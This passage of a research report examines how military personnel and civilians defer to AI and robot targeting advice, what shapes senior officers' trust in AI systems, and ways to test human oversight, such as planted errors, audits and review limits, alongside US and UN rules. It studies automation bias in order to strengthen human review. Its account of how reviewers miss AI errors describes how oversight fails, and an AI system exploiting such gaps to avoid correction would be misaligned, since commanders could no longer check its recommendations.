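| Of those, changed again after the second | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Including cadets who had kept their first answer, about 34 of the 62 changed their answer after the second recommendation, all towards protecting civilians. Sixteen of the 30 who had changed after the first recommendation returned to their original answer. About a third of the whole group finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their original one did, while only one cadet finished with an answer that protected them less.

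Few cadets fully followed the first recommendation. The median answer moved from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale, although the advice favoured 5. Some cadets said they had looked for a way to reduce total deaths without sacrificing only civilians.

The robot influenced cadets about as much as the human did, but the groups were too small to show that the two were equivalent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference after the first recommendation runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's. The advice also came in writing, so the adviser's physical form may have mattered less than it would have face to face. One cadet in the human group wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was" (SIEMA was the study's name for the adviser).

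Cadets' comments about the robot were more critical than their answers suggest. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by a person questioned that person's basic ability to reason morally, though one called his adviser an idiot. Cadets can evidently distrust machines in principle and still be influenced by a machine's argument.

No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets could have changed their answers simply because they thought again. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order. The second may have influenced them so strongly because it came last, because it gave them permission to return to their first answer, or because they found it more convincing. Wolff's dissertation research at the University of Regensburg supports the last explanation. Across nine moral dilemmas, advice based on duties and prohibitions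 reliably changed people's choices, while advice to maximise the overall good had little effect. Wolff also found that AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did.

The cadets may have had good reasons to change their minds. The options already included the total deaths, and the first recommendation drew attention to them. An adviser that presented both considerations together would let the cadet weigh them. If it had presented only the first, about half of these cadets would have ended up with a different answer.

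### Civilians who gave way to a robot

People deferred to the AI far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants, 135 university students and 423 US adults recruited online, carried out a simulated drone mission. To make them take it seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and the aftermath of a drone strike.

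In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it disagreed at random, half the time.

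| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions to kill or spare that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

If people's first answers were as accurate in those trials as they were overall, they changed about two right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer they corrected. That assumption is likely to hold because the robot disagreed at random, so someone who is right 72 per cent of the time will also be right in about 72 per cent of the cases where it disagrees.

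Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Students responded similarly to a life-sized robot and a projection of one. Online, people changed their answers 68 per cent of the time with a humanlike robot and 65 per cent with a machine that displayed its assessment in a text box. Participants were more willing to change an identification of enemies than one of civilians, so it was easier to persuade them not to kill than to kill.

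Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but it is debatable whether the participants could have known better. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot disagreed, and nobody told them which answers were right. Their only other clue to the robot's reliability was how often it disagreed. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a typical student in about four trials out of 12, while the random one disagreed in six. Few people could notice that difference while trying to remember symbols.

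Many were also close to guessing. Students who changed their answer had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. If people think they have an even chance of being right, it makes sense to follow an adviser they believe is better. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, but they were wrong to assume it was better without evidence.

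### What could explain the difference

The Australian cadets deferred to contradictory labels in perhaps 3 per cent of cases, and at most about 10 per cent, while Holbrook's participants did so in about 60 per cent. Both groups received a warning, so a warning cannot explain such a large difference.

The most likely reason is that the Australians could keep watching the person on the screen while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. This affected both their confidence and their ability to check. It also let the Australians discover that the labels were unreliable, while Holbrook's participants never caught the robot in a definite mistake. Similarly, people in the simulated nuclear crisis launched far less often on an AI's advice after seeing it fail once.

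Blurring the footage should then have made the Australian cadets more deferential, but the study detected no increase. With only 27 cadets, it could have missed a modest one. The blurring may also have been too mild, since the cadets remained confident. People probably turn to advice when they feel unsure, but they can be wrong without feeling unsure, as were the cadets who shot people holding cameras.

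The type of question also matters. A gunner can look to see whether someone is holding a rifle, but observation can't determine how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth. This difference may explain why advice influenced the Belgian and US cadets in their moral dilemmas. Those cadets were influenced despite their military training, so training is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the Australians and Holbrook's civilians.

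None of this explains why Belgian participants followed advice that was obviously wrong. One possibility is that their AI was usually right. *Split-Second Decisions* describes the AI's suggestions as wrong only "sometimes", while about half the Australian labels were wrong. People tend to check a system less when it is usually right, so the Australian results may underestimate how much a gunner would defer to a more reliable system in service.

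Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the AI right 80 per cent of the time in future experiments. About half the participants would then see no mistake in the first three labels. Researchers could show the same clips to cadets and civilians, and randomly remove the picture before some of them decide. If cadets also deferred to the AI more than half the time without the picture, the Australians' resistance would have come from what was on the screen rather than from their training.

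## What senior officers say would earn their trust

Senior officers choose the AI systems that cadets will use once they become officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust such a system. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the armed forces will draw future generals and admirals from this group. The number of civilians a system killed affected their trust far more than anything else. Precision, human involvement and regulation also mattered.

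Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable survey responses in *Trust but verify* (2024), an earlier account of the same work. Each officer rated nine systems, for a total of more than 800 ratings. Lushenko calls the respondents a convenience sample, meaning he surveyed people he could reach, and they do not represent the US military as a whole.

### How the experiment worked

A conjoint experiment shows people many versions of something, varies the features at random, and measures how much each feature changes their opinion. The officers Lushenko surveyed read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength, with the technology described by nine features. The two systems below are invented, but their features come from his lists.

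| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground | Air |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | Strikes |
| Precision | Maximum | Moderate |
| Control | Shared by person and machine | Fully autonomous |
| Civilian casualties | 0–2 | 200–220 |
| Soldiers saved | 20–22 | 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High |
| Regulation | International | None |
| Also used by | China | France |

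In Lushenko's experiment, officers saw one AI system at a time and rated their trust in it from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). In many other conjoint experiments, participants see two systems side by side and choose the one they prefer.

Suppose an officer gives System A a 4 and System B a 2. The systems differ in every feature, so these two ratings can't show which difference mattered. But about 270 of the 800 ratings would concern fully autonomous systems, and another 270 or so would concern systems with shared control. Because chance decided the other eight features, both sets should contain a similar mix of precise and imprecise systems, deadly and harmless ones, and so on. The gap between their average ratings therefore measures the effect of autonomy. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

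effect of full autonomy = 0.59 (average when fully autonomous) − 0.68 (average when control is shared) = −0.09

Multiplying by four turns this back into points on the original scale, a drop of about 0.4.

He also showed officers the same scenario before and after the nine systems. Their two answers matched 87 per cent of the time, so most officers were not answering at random.

### What raised and lowered trust

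| Change to the system | Effect on trust (0–1 scale) | In points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

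If the effects are additive, a system would need maximum precision, international regulation, an intelligence role and a high contribution to the mission to offset the highest level of civilian casualties. Some officers weighed those casualties against American lives. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. But across the sample, saving soldiers affected trust less than killing civilians did. Officers also trusted any system less if it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it helped the mission.

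The officers in Lushenko's study preferred shared control to both manual control and full autonomy, and they disliked full autonomy most in systems that carry out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for a strike system "without a human to hold accountable". Yet in the Stanford and Hoover crisis game, an AI weapon's accuracy had no detectable effect on the rules experts set for it. Study design may explain part of this difference. Lushenko's officers saw precision vary between systems, which drew attention to it, while each team in the crisis game saw only one accuracy figure.

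Officers' average trust in AI was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under US rules, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but the evidence supports only a preference for regulation over none. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for AI also tended to trust it more, though this result was weaker.

Because precision and casualties varied independently of regulation, differences in described performance don't explain why officers trusted regulated systems more. They may have assumed that regulators had tested the systems. Lushenko also suggests that political approval can protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong, which may have appealed to officers. That protection would make an officer more comfortable using a system, but it wouldn't help the officer spot its mistakes.

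Neither the platform nor which other countries used the technology made a clear difference to officers' trust. They did not trust a system more because China or Russia had it, and one officer worried that China might have developed ways to defeat it.

The officers' ratings were fairly favourable, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical. Averages of around 0.65 correspond to 3.6 out of 5, which is above the midpoint. Systems with the highest civilian casualties averaged 0.47, only just below the midpoint.

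Lushenko's article concerns AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war or how to end one. But the survey's scenario described a technology used by Army forces in battle, and *Trust but verify* presents the same survey as a study of battlefield technology. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level, because their job is to connect battlefield operations to strategy. Another of his experiments gives some reason to doubt this.

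### Supporting a system without trusting it

Lushenko (2023) describes this other experiment in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. He ran it at the same two colleges in the same month. Each officer read either a description of one of four kinds of AI-enabled warfare or a baseline that did not specify the level of decision or the kind of oversight.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
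|---|---|---|
| **Battlefield decisions** | "Centaur" warfare | "Minotaur" warfare |
| **Strategic decisions** | "Mosaic" warfare | "Singleton" warfare |

Minotaur warfare is combat in which a machine directs people, while singleton warfare gives a machine wide latitude in deciding how a country fights the whole war.

Officers trusted singleton warfare least, at 18.8 per cent below the baseline, compared with 10.5 per cent below for mosaic warfare. Trust therefore seems to depend on both the level of decision-making and the kind of oversight. A survey about battlefield technology may not show how far officers would trust an AI that advises a president.

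The officers also rated how much they supported each kind of warfare. They supported minotaur warfare more than any other kind, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders consider vital against a strong enemy. He also suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept it, because Army and Navy plans for future war depend on it.

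These comparisons are probably less precise than those in the conjoint experiment, because each officer judged only one description. If about 100 officers took part here too, each of the five groups had only about 20.

### Cadets and British officers

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

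This is the clearest difference by rank in Lushenko's work, but experience may not be the cause. The cadets were also a generation younger and had less education, and in the second experiment more educated officers trusted AI less. Lushenko found only limited differences by rank among the war college officers, but most of those officers held similar ranks, so the survey was a weak test of whether rank matters.

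Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also studied cadets. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko says both this study and his war college research found that military personnel do not endorse handing decisions over to machines entirely. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss what the cadet research means for training. Lushenko says that cadets can learn to trust and support minotaur warfare. Sparrow warns against deferring to young people just because they grew up with digital technology, since familiarity can also make people less critical of it.

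The British evidence is much less relevant than Lushenko suggests. He cites Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, as showing that senior British officers use similar standards to judge AI. But that study is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to take people beyond normal physical or mental limits. An officer's views on a drug that keeps soldiers awake are poor evidence of whether he would trust targeting software. Miron and colleagues ran nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about nine ethical principles for augmentation. Some of these, such as accountability and respect for international law, would also apply to AI, but others, such as informed consent, mainly protect the person being augmented.

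### Why stated trust may not predict behaviour

The war college officers rated AI systems without having to use them, so they had no target to approve, no deadline and no wrong recommendation to catch. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, but he writes that his findings contradict earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The survey can't show this, because it gave officers no opportunity to defer. It shows that officers have standards for AI systems, but not whether they would apply them when given a recommendation.

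The descriptions also included facts that a commander would not have. Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust, but before a strike the commander has only an estimate of them, possibly from the same software that recommended the target. An officer who would reject a system that kills 200 civilians may well approve a strike that the software wrongly estimates will kill two.

In two of the cadet experiments, the cadets' attitudes toward AI did not match their decisions. The West Point cadets trusted AI about as much as the public did but followed its mistakes less often. In the other experiment, cadets who doubted the morals of their robot adviser were still swayed by it.

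A trust rating also covers a whole system, but oversight depends on judging individual recommendations. Suppose two officers each give a targeting system 4 out of 5. One approves everything it recommends, and the other rejects the few targets that don't match the surveillance video. Their ratings would not show this difference. Low ratings are just as ambiguous, because an officer who distrusts a system might check it carefully, ignore its good advice, or approve its targets anyway under orders.

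Lushenko notes that leaders set norms that shape how subordinates adopt technology, so some officers may report the attitude toward AI they think the military expects rather than their own. An anonymous survey reduces this pressure, but officers still face it in a staff room with a general present.

Researchers could measure the gap by asking officers to rate a system and then giving them its recommendations, some of which are wrong. The Army War College already has a suitable exercise. In the podcast, Lushenko describes dividing a class into three groups. One planned without AI, one used AI to look for anything they had missed, and one used it from the start. If the college surveyed the officers' trust beforehand and planted errors in the AI's output, it could see whether the officers who reported the most trust caught the fewest errors.

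### Why the attitudes still matter

A senior officer's attitude toward AI can affect which recommendations other people receive, even if it does little to predict how he would handle a particular one himself. Lushenko argues that seniority gives these officers some influence over how the military develops AI systems, trains people to use them and fits them into its operations. An officer who insists on high precision could delay a system that isn't ready, while one who distrusts a good system could order so many checks that targeting slows and the system loses its value. Lushenko cites research showing that new military technology can disappoint because its users don't trust it.

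Lushenko concedes that political leaders or military superiors may order senior officers to adopt AI. They would still influence how their subordinates use it. A commander can give a targeting team time to examine each recommendation or demand a fixed number of strikes a day, and can praise or punish an analyst who delays a strike. These choices could matter more than the analyst's trust in the software.

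The difference between senior officers and cadets could cause problems if senior officers adopt a system for its speed despite distrusting it, then hand it to junior officers who are more tolerant of its errors. The senior officers' doubts would prevent mistakes only if they led to orders, training or limits on the system's use. Lushenko's surveys did not follow any system from adoption to use, so they do not show whether this happens. In the podcast, Sparrow warns senior commanders not to assume that younger people will feel or behave as they do.

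## Designing oversight that can change a decision

A commander who wants reviewers to catch a system's mistakes can change what they see, how they train, how much time they have and who argues with them. Researchers and officers have proposed six such measures. Randomised comparisons in the simulated nuclear crisis and at West Point examined two of them, exposure to failures and testing labels. The evidence for the other four is less direct, and some of it comes from medicine and aviation.

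### A judgement before the advice

Reviewers can record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation. They can then compare the two, which should weaken the anchoring that misled the Army War College team. This also leaves a record of each disagreement, so a supervisor can later see how often a reviewer deferred to the software and whether the reviewer's original judgement or the recommendation was right.

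Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this idea in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who entered provisional findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it without making them better judges of the AI, so the measure may reduce over-deference but also lead people to reject correct advice.

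It is also hard to apply to targeting, because a file usually reaches the reviewer only after the software has nominated someone, so the reviewer knows about the nomination even if the software's score is hidden. An armed force could mix in files on people the software did not nominate, but if these made up half the queue, the workload would double. Forming a separate judgement also takes time, which a planning staff has but a Patriot crew with one minute probably doesn't. Hurried reviewers may also just enter the answer they expect the software to give.

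### Training with realistic failures

Trainees may never see a good system fail unless an instructor arranges it. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, about 36 per cent of trainees who each see 20 recommendations will see no mistakes (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Those trainees may conclude that checking is wasted effort.

In the simulated nuclear crisis, participants who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to launch on its advice. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested a different kind of training and found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission in a simulated flight task, but not errors of omission. Instructors who want to reduce omissions may therefore need drills in which the software fails to flag a real threat.

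Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that the Army should build such failures into its most demanding exercises. Units already practise with maps and compasses in case they lose GPS, and he wants them to practise with AI that is wrong, slow or unresponsive. He also proposes experiments that vary fatigue and stress, because a tired unit may make many more AI-related mistakes than a rested one. These experiments could help the Army set operating limits for people working with AI, as it already does for its tanks.

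Exercise time is expensive, and instructors would have to update the planted failures whenever the software changed. Otherwise trainees could learn to spot faults that the supplier has already fixed. They could also learn to distrust every recommendation, so instructors should include some that look wrong but turn out to be right.

### Source data the reviewer can check

Reviewers who see only a name and a score can't catch a mistaken identity. They need the underlying records to check whether the phone still belongs to the suspect or whether the photograph shows the right building. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the source closed the gap in approval between intelligence from AI and intelligence from humans, but the experiments didn't show that participants caught more errors.

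Medical evidence suggests that having the source data is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists could see the whole image, which is the source data for this task.

| Radiologists' experience | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
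|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced professionals did better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice. They were doing a version of their normal work, so their results are a serious warning for any armed force that relies on experts to look at the evidence.

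A targeting interface could direct reviewers to the information most likely to reveal a mistake, such as evidence against the recommendation or the fact that several records come from the same source. Reviewers would need time to read this material, and they may not be cleared to see all of it. If the software selects the records, it may leave out the one that would have exposed its error.

### Test results for present conditions

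The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when they read that an adviser was well tested. An accurate label describing that testing would help reviewers decide where to focus, but an adviser can be much more or less accurate in the field than it was in tests.

Suppose a system correctly flags 95 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. If half the vehicles in the test are launchers, 95 per cent of its alerts are right. Now suppose that only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher in the area where the army uses it:

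share of alerts that are right = (0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

The software hasn't changed, but half of its alerts are now wrong. A label that gives the test result would encourage officers to approve nearly all the alerts. It would be more useful to show the share of recommendations likely to be right in the current location, weather and phase of the war. If nobody has tested the system in similar conditions, the label should make that clear.

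Such labels need frequent testing to stay accurate, because software updates and enemy deception can make old results irrelevant. The Pentagon's operational test office is an obvious choice to run these tests, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

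### A staff member who argues against the plan

A commander can order one staff member to look for reasons the AI's plan would fail. On the Army War College team, a player with that job might have checked the resources before the others built on Donovan's plan.

There is some evidence that automation reduces the discussion in which people catch mistakes. Hay's Modern War Institute article describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. Crews with the automated cues were more likely to follow wrong guidance, and they talked less before acting.

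A second person adds little protection unless they have a separate task. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged. An assigned critic might do better, but they did not test one.

The critic needs direct access to the source data, since someone who reads only the AI's summary will probably miss the same facts as everyone else. The critic also needs enough authority to make the staff stop and answer. Even then, the role can become a formality, where a junior officer raises a few mild objections and the staff moves on. The role also takes one person away from other work, and a persuasive critic could talk the staff out of a good plan.

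### A limit on approvals

Fifty targets a day can take either a few minutes or more than a full day to review:

50 targets × 20 seconds = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

50 targets × 30 minutes = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours

At the first pace, one officer could quickly approve all 50 targets. At the second, if each reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, finishing the list in one day takes five people, each handling at most 12 targets. A limit of 12 targets per reviewer per day would stop a commander from giving the whole list to one person and still describing the review as careful.

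Reviewing each target for 30 minutes would not necessarily require an enormous staff. A campaign that strikes 430 targets a day, roughly the Israeli army's average early in the Gaza war, would need 36 reviewers, far fewer people than worked in the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. But qualified reviewers are scarce, and the estimate assumes that every file needs only one review.

Direct evidence on whether more time prevents over-deference is mixed. A few more seconds helped people assigning uncrewed vehicles but not the participants in *Split-Second Decisions*, and neither experiment compared seconds with half an hour. Extra time should help most when officers have something useful to check, such as a second source, and very little when the screen shows only a score.

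Officers can also get around a limit. A commander might combine 40 buildings into one "target package" and count it as a single approval, so the limit should apply to the individual people or places under attack. Emergencies such as incoming missiles have to be exempt, but the limit will no longer achieve anything if commanders start to classify ordinary strikes as urgent.

### Catching errors without rejecting good advice

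Several of these measures could make reviewers reject more advice, both right and wrong. To see why, suppose a reviewer feels some suspicion about each recommendation and rejects it if that suspicion exceeds a cut-off. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some wrong ones look convincing and some right ones look odd. In the standard version of this model, suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and the gap between the averages measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart.

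The invented figures below describe 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The gap and the cut-off are in standard deviations, and the cut-off is measured from the average suspicion for correct recommendations.

| | Gap | Cut-off | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 900 |
| Same reviewer after a stern warning | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84 of 100 | 278 of 900 |
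| Reviewer with better evidence | 2.5 | 1.5 | 84 of 100 | 60 of 900 |

The warning stops 34 more wrong strikes but leads to 218 more missed good targets. It is worthwhile only if one wrong strike is more than about 6.4 times as bad as one missed target. Better evidence stops the same 34 wrong strikes without any more missed targets. A supervisor who counted only the caught errors would think the two had worked equally well.

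Warnings, training with failures and assigned critics may mostly lower the cut-off. Useful source data, accurate test results and practice at the task itself are more likely to widen the gap. To find out which has happened, a commander needs the over-deference and under-use rates from before and after the change. Deciding in advance how many missed targets are acceptable to prevent one wrong strike also helps, because otherwise people can choose whichever rate supports the decision they already prefer.

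### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct test of oversight is to plant recommendations that the organisers know are wrong and count how many the reviewers stop. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. With military targets, the test should be run in an exercise or a copy of the live queue, because if reviewers missed a planted target in the live queue, somebody could be killed.

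The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as treating a militant's old phone number as current or proposing a plan that ignores cloud cover. The reviewer must have enough information to detect them. Organisers can check this by giving a separate group the same files without the AI's recommendation. If that group also misses most of the errors, the main problem is the evidence or the reviewers' skill. If it catches them but reviewers who saw the recommendation miss them, the recommendation is the likely cause.

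Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80 per cent. With so few trials, the Wilson method gives a better 95 per cent interval than the usual formula:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96, which gives a range from 58 to 92 per cent. The reviewer may be missing as few as one error in 12, or more than two in five. A reviewer whose true rate is 90 per cent would catch 16 or fewer of the 20 errors about 13 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is only 60 per cent would catch 16 or more about 5 per cent of the time.

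Estimating a reviewer's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 planted errors, and estimating it to within 5 points takes nearly 250. An armed force could reach those numbers by combining results from many reviewers, but the average might hide one person who catches almost nothing.

The exercise must also include plenty of correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 planted errors and still be useless. Planted errors shouldn't be too common. If one recommendation in five is wrong during the test but only one in 50 is wrong in service, reviewers will probably be more alert in the test. Organisers can reduce this problem by spreading the errors over weeks of normal training and not telling reviewers when they are being tested.

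### Overrides, outcomes and review times

Exercises can't show exactly how people behave in war, so armed forces also need records from operations. A useful log would include the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and reasons, whether a superior reversed that decision, and what investigators later learned about the target. Recording reversals matters because a reviewer who spots errors but can't stop the strike provides only nominal oversight.

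An override rate means little by itself, but a rate of zero can be evidence of missed errors when the system's error rate is known. If a system is wrong 3 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 500 of its recommendations contain no errors is less than one in a million. An officer who approved all 500 almost certainly approved some bad ones.

Overrides also have to be compared with the errors that nobody caught. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 1,000 recommendations, and investigators find that 20 of the rejections were correct. This looks like a good record. Investigators then re-examine a random tenth of the 970 approvals and find that three of those 97 were wrong, which suggests about 30 wrong approvals in total:

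share of errors caught = 20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent. But without the audit, nobody would know that the reviewers might have missed more errors than they caught. Investigators will also struggle to judge some rejections, because the army may never learn whether a building it left alone was a legitimate target.

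Review times help show whether reviewers had time to check files carefully. If a file takes at least five minutes to read and the median approval takes 20 seconds, at least half of approvals are made without reading the whole file. Long review times are weaker evidence of careful checking, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Records of which source documents reviewers opened, and whether they spent longer on suspicious files than on straightforward ones, are more informative. These records could also show whether checking gets worse towards the end of a shift.

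### What the rules require

The 2023 US directive, the Political Declaration on military AI and the UN agreement of November 2026 do not require evidence that reviewers catch errors, though the directive comes closest to doing so.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the armed forces can use certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" this judgement. The demonstration could be a planted-error test, but the directive does not require one or set a minimum score, so it might be enough to show that operators understand the screen and can press the stop button.

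This review also leaves out many of the systems that produce recommendations. It doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, or some supervised defences against missile attacks on bases, a role much like Patriot's. The services must still certify that operators of these weapons have been trained to exercise judgement, but that certification doesn't measure how many errors they catch. The directive as a whole covers only weapon systems. It includes targeting software that is part of a weapon, but apparently not a separate program that drafts target lists for a staff.

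The Pentagon could strengthen this with little new language. The directive already counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, and it requires realistic testing to minimise it. Officials could reasonably ask for reviewers' error rates as part of that testing. Outsiders would struggle to know if they did, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

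President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that the order contained more continuity than change. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions in it.

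The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further, requiring weapons to keep records of their target-selection data and logic and creating a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators could use both to study oversight, but they would also need records of the reviewer's choices. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association called the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put safeguards in the bill.

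The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI. The framework could include tests of the people who use the models, because a model's accuracy doesn't show how many of its mistakes those people would stop.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Kahn notes that it refers to automation bias. It calls for rigorous testing of systems and for training that helps personnel understand their limits and reduce this bias, but it does not call for states to measure whether the training worked.

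The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At their November 2026 conference in Geneva, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

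Even a binding treaty might not cover most decision-support systems. The UN describes autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, but with a decision-support system, a person approves each recommended strike. Kahn points out that the experts' working text mentions automation bias, which gives states a starting point if they want the new instrument to address the quality of human review.

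### The dispute over human approval

Some critics think human approval is an inadequate safeguard however the rules describe it. Kahn argues that it can even increase the risk of accidents by adding work for people already under stress. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", which requires more than signing off on a decision.

Career incentives strengthen the critics' case. Hay argues in the Modern War Institute article that a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can say he used the best tool available. An officer with real doubts about a target might therefore approve it anyway. Better source data would not fix this, but commanders could help by protecting officers who reject a recommendation for good reasons, even if it later proves correct.

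Kahn thinks armed forces should keep relying on human judgement and can make it work through testing, training and doctrine. Few companies have as much control over how their people learn and operate, and armed forces also have decades of experience with complex automation. She suggests that they could become better than the commercial sector at managing AI's risks.

Control over training only helps if the training teaches the right lesson. The US Army, for example, trained its Patriot crews to trust the system. Feedback also matters. When a carrier launch goes wrong, the Navy knows within seconds, so it can learn whether the pilot or the flight computer is more reliable. But a strike on the wrong man may look like a success, with the building destroyed and the target recorded as dead. The army may never discover the mistake, and the officer who approved the strike may become more confident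 in the software.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes reports after each operation on where the AI's choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These would provide some of the missing feedback, but a board can investigate only the failures that somebody notices. Planted errors and random audits of approved targets can reveal the others.

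Tests with planted errors can also help settle the dispute for a particular unit and task. If reviewers catch nearly all the errors under realistic pressure without rejecting many good recommendations, the critics are wrong about that unit. If reviewers still miss half of them after better training and more time, a second signature from someone looking at the same screen is unlikely to help. The commander would then have to slow the operation down, use the system only for targets that reviewers can check, or stop using it to recommend strikes.
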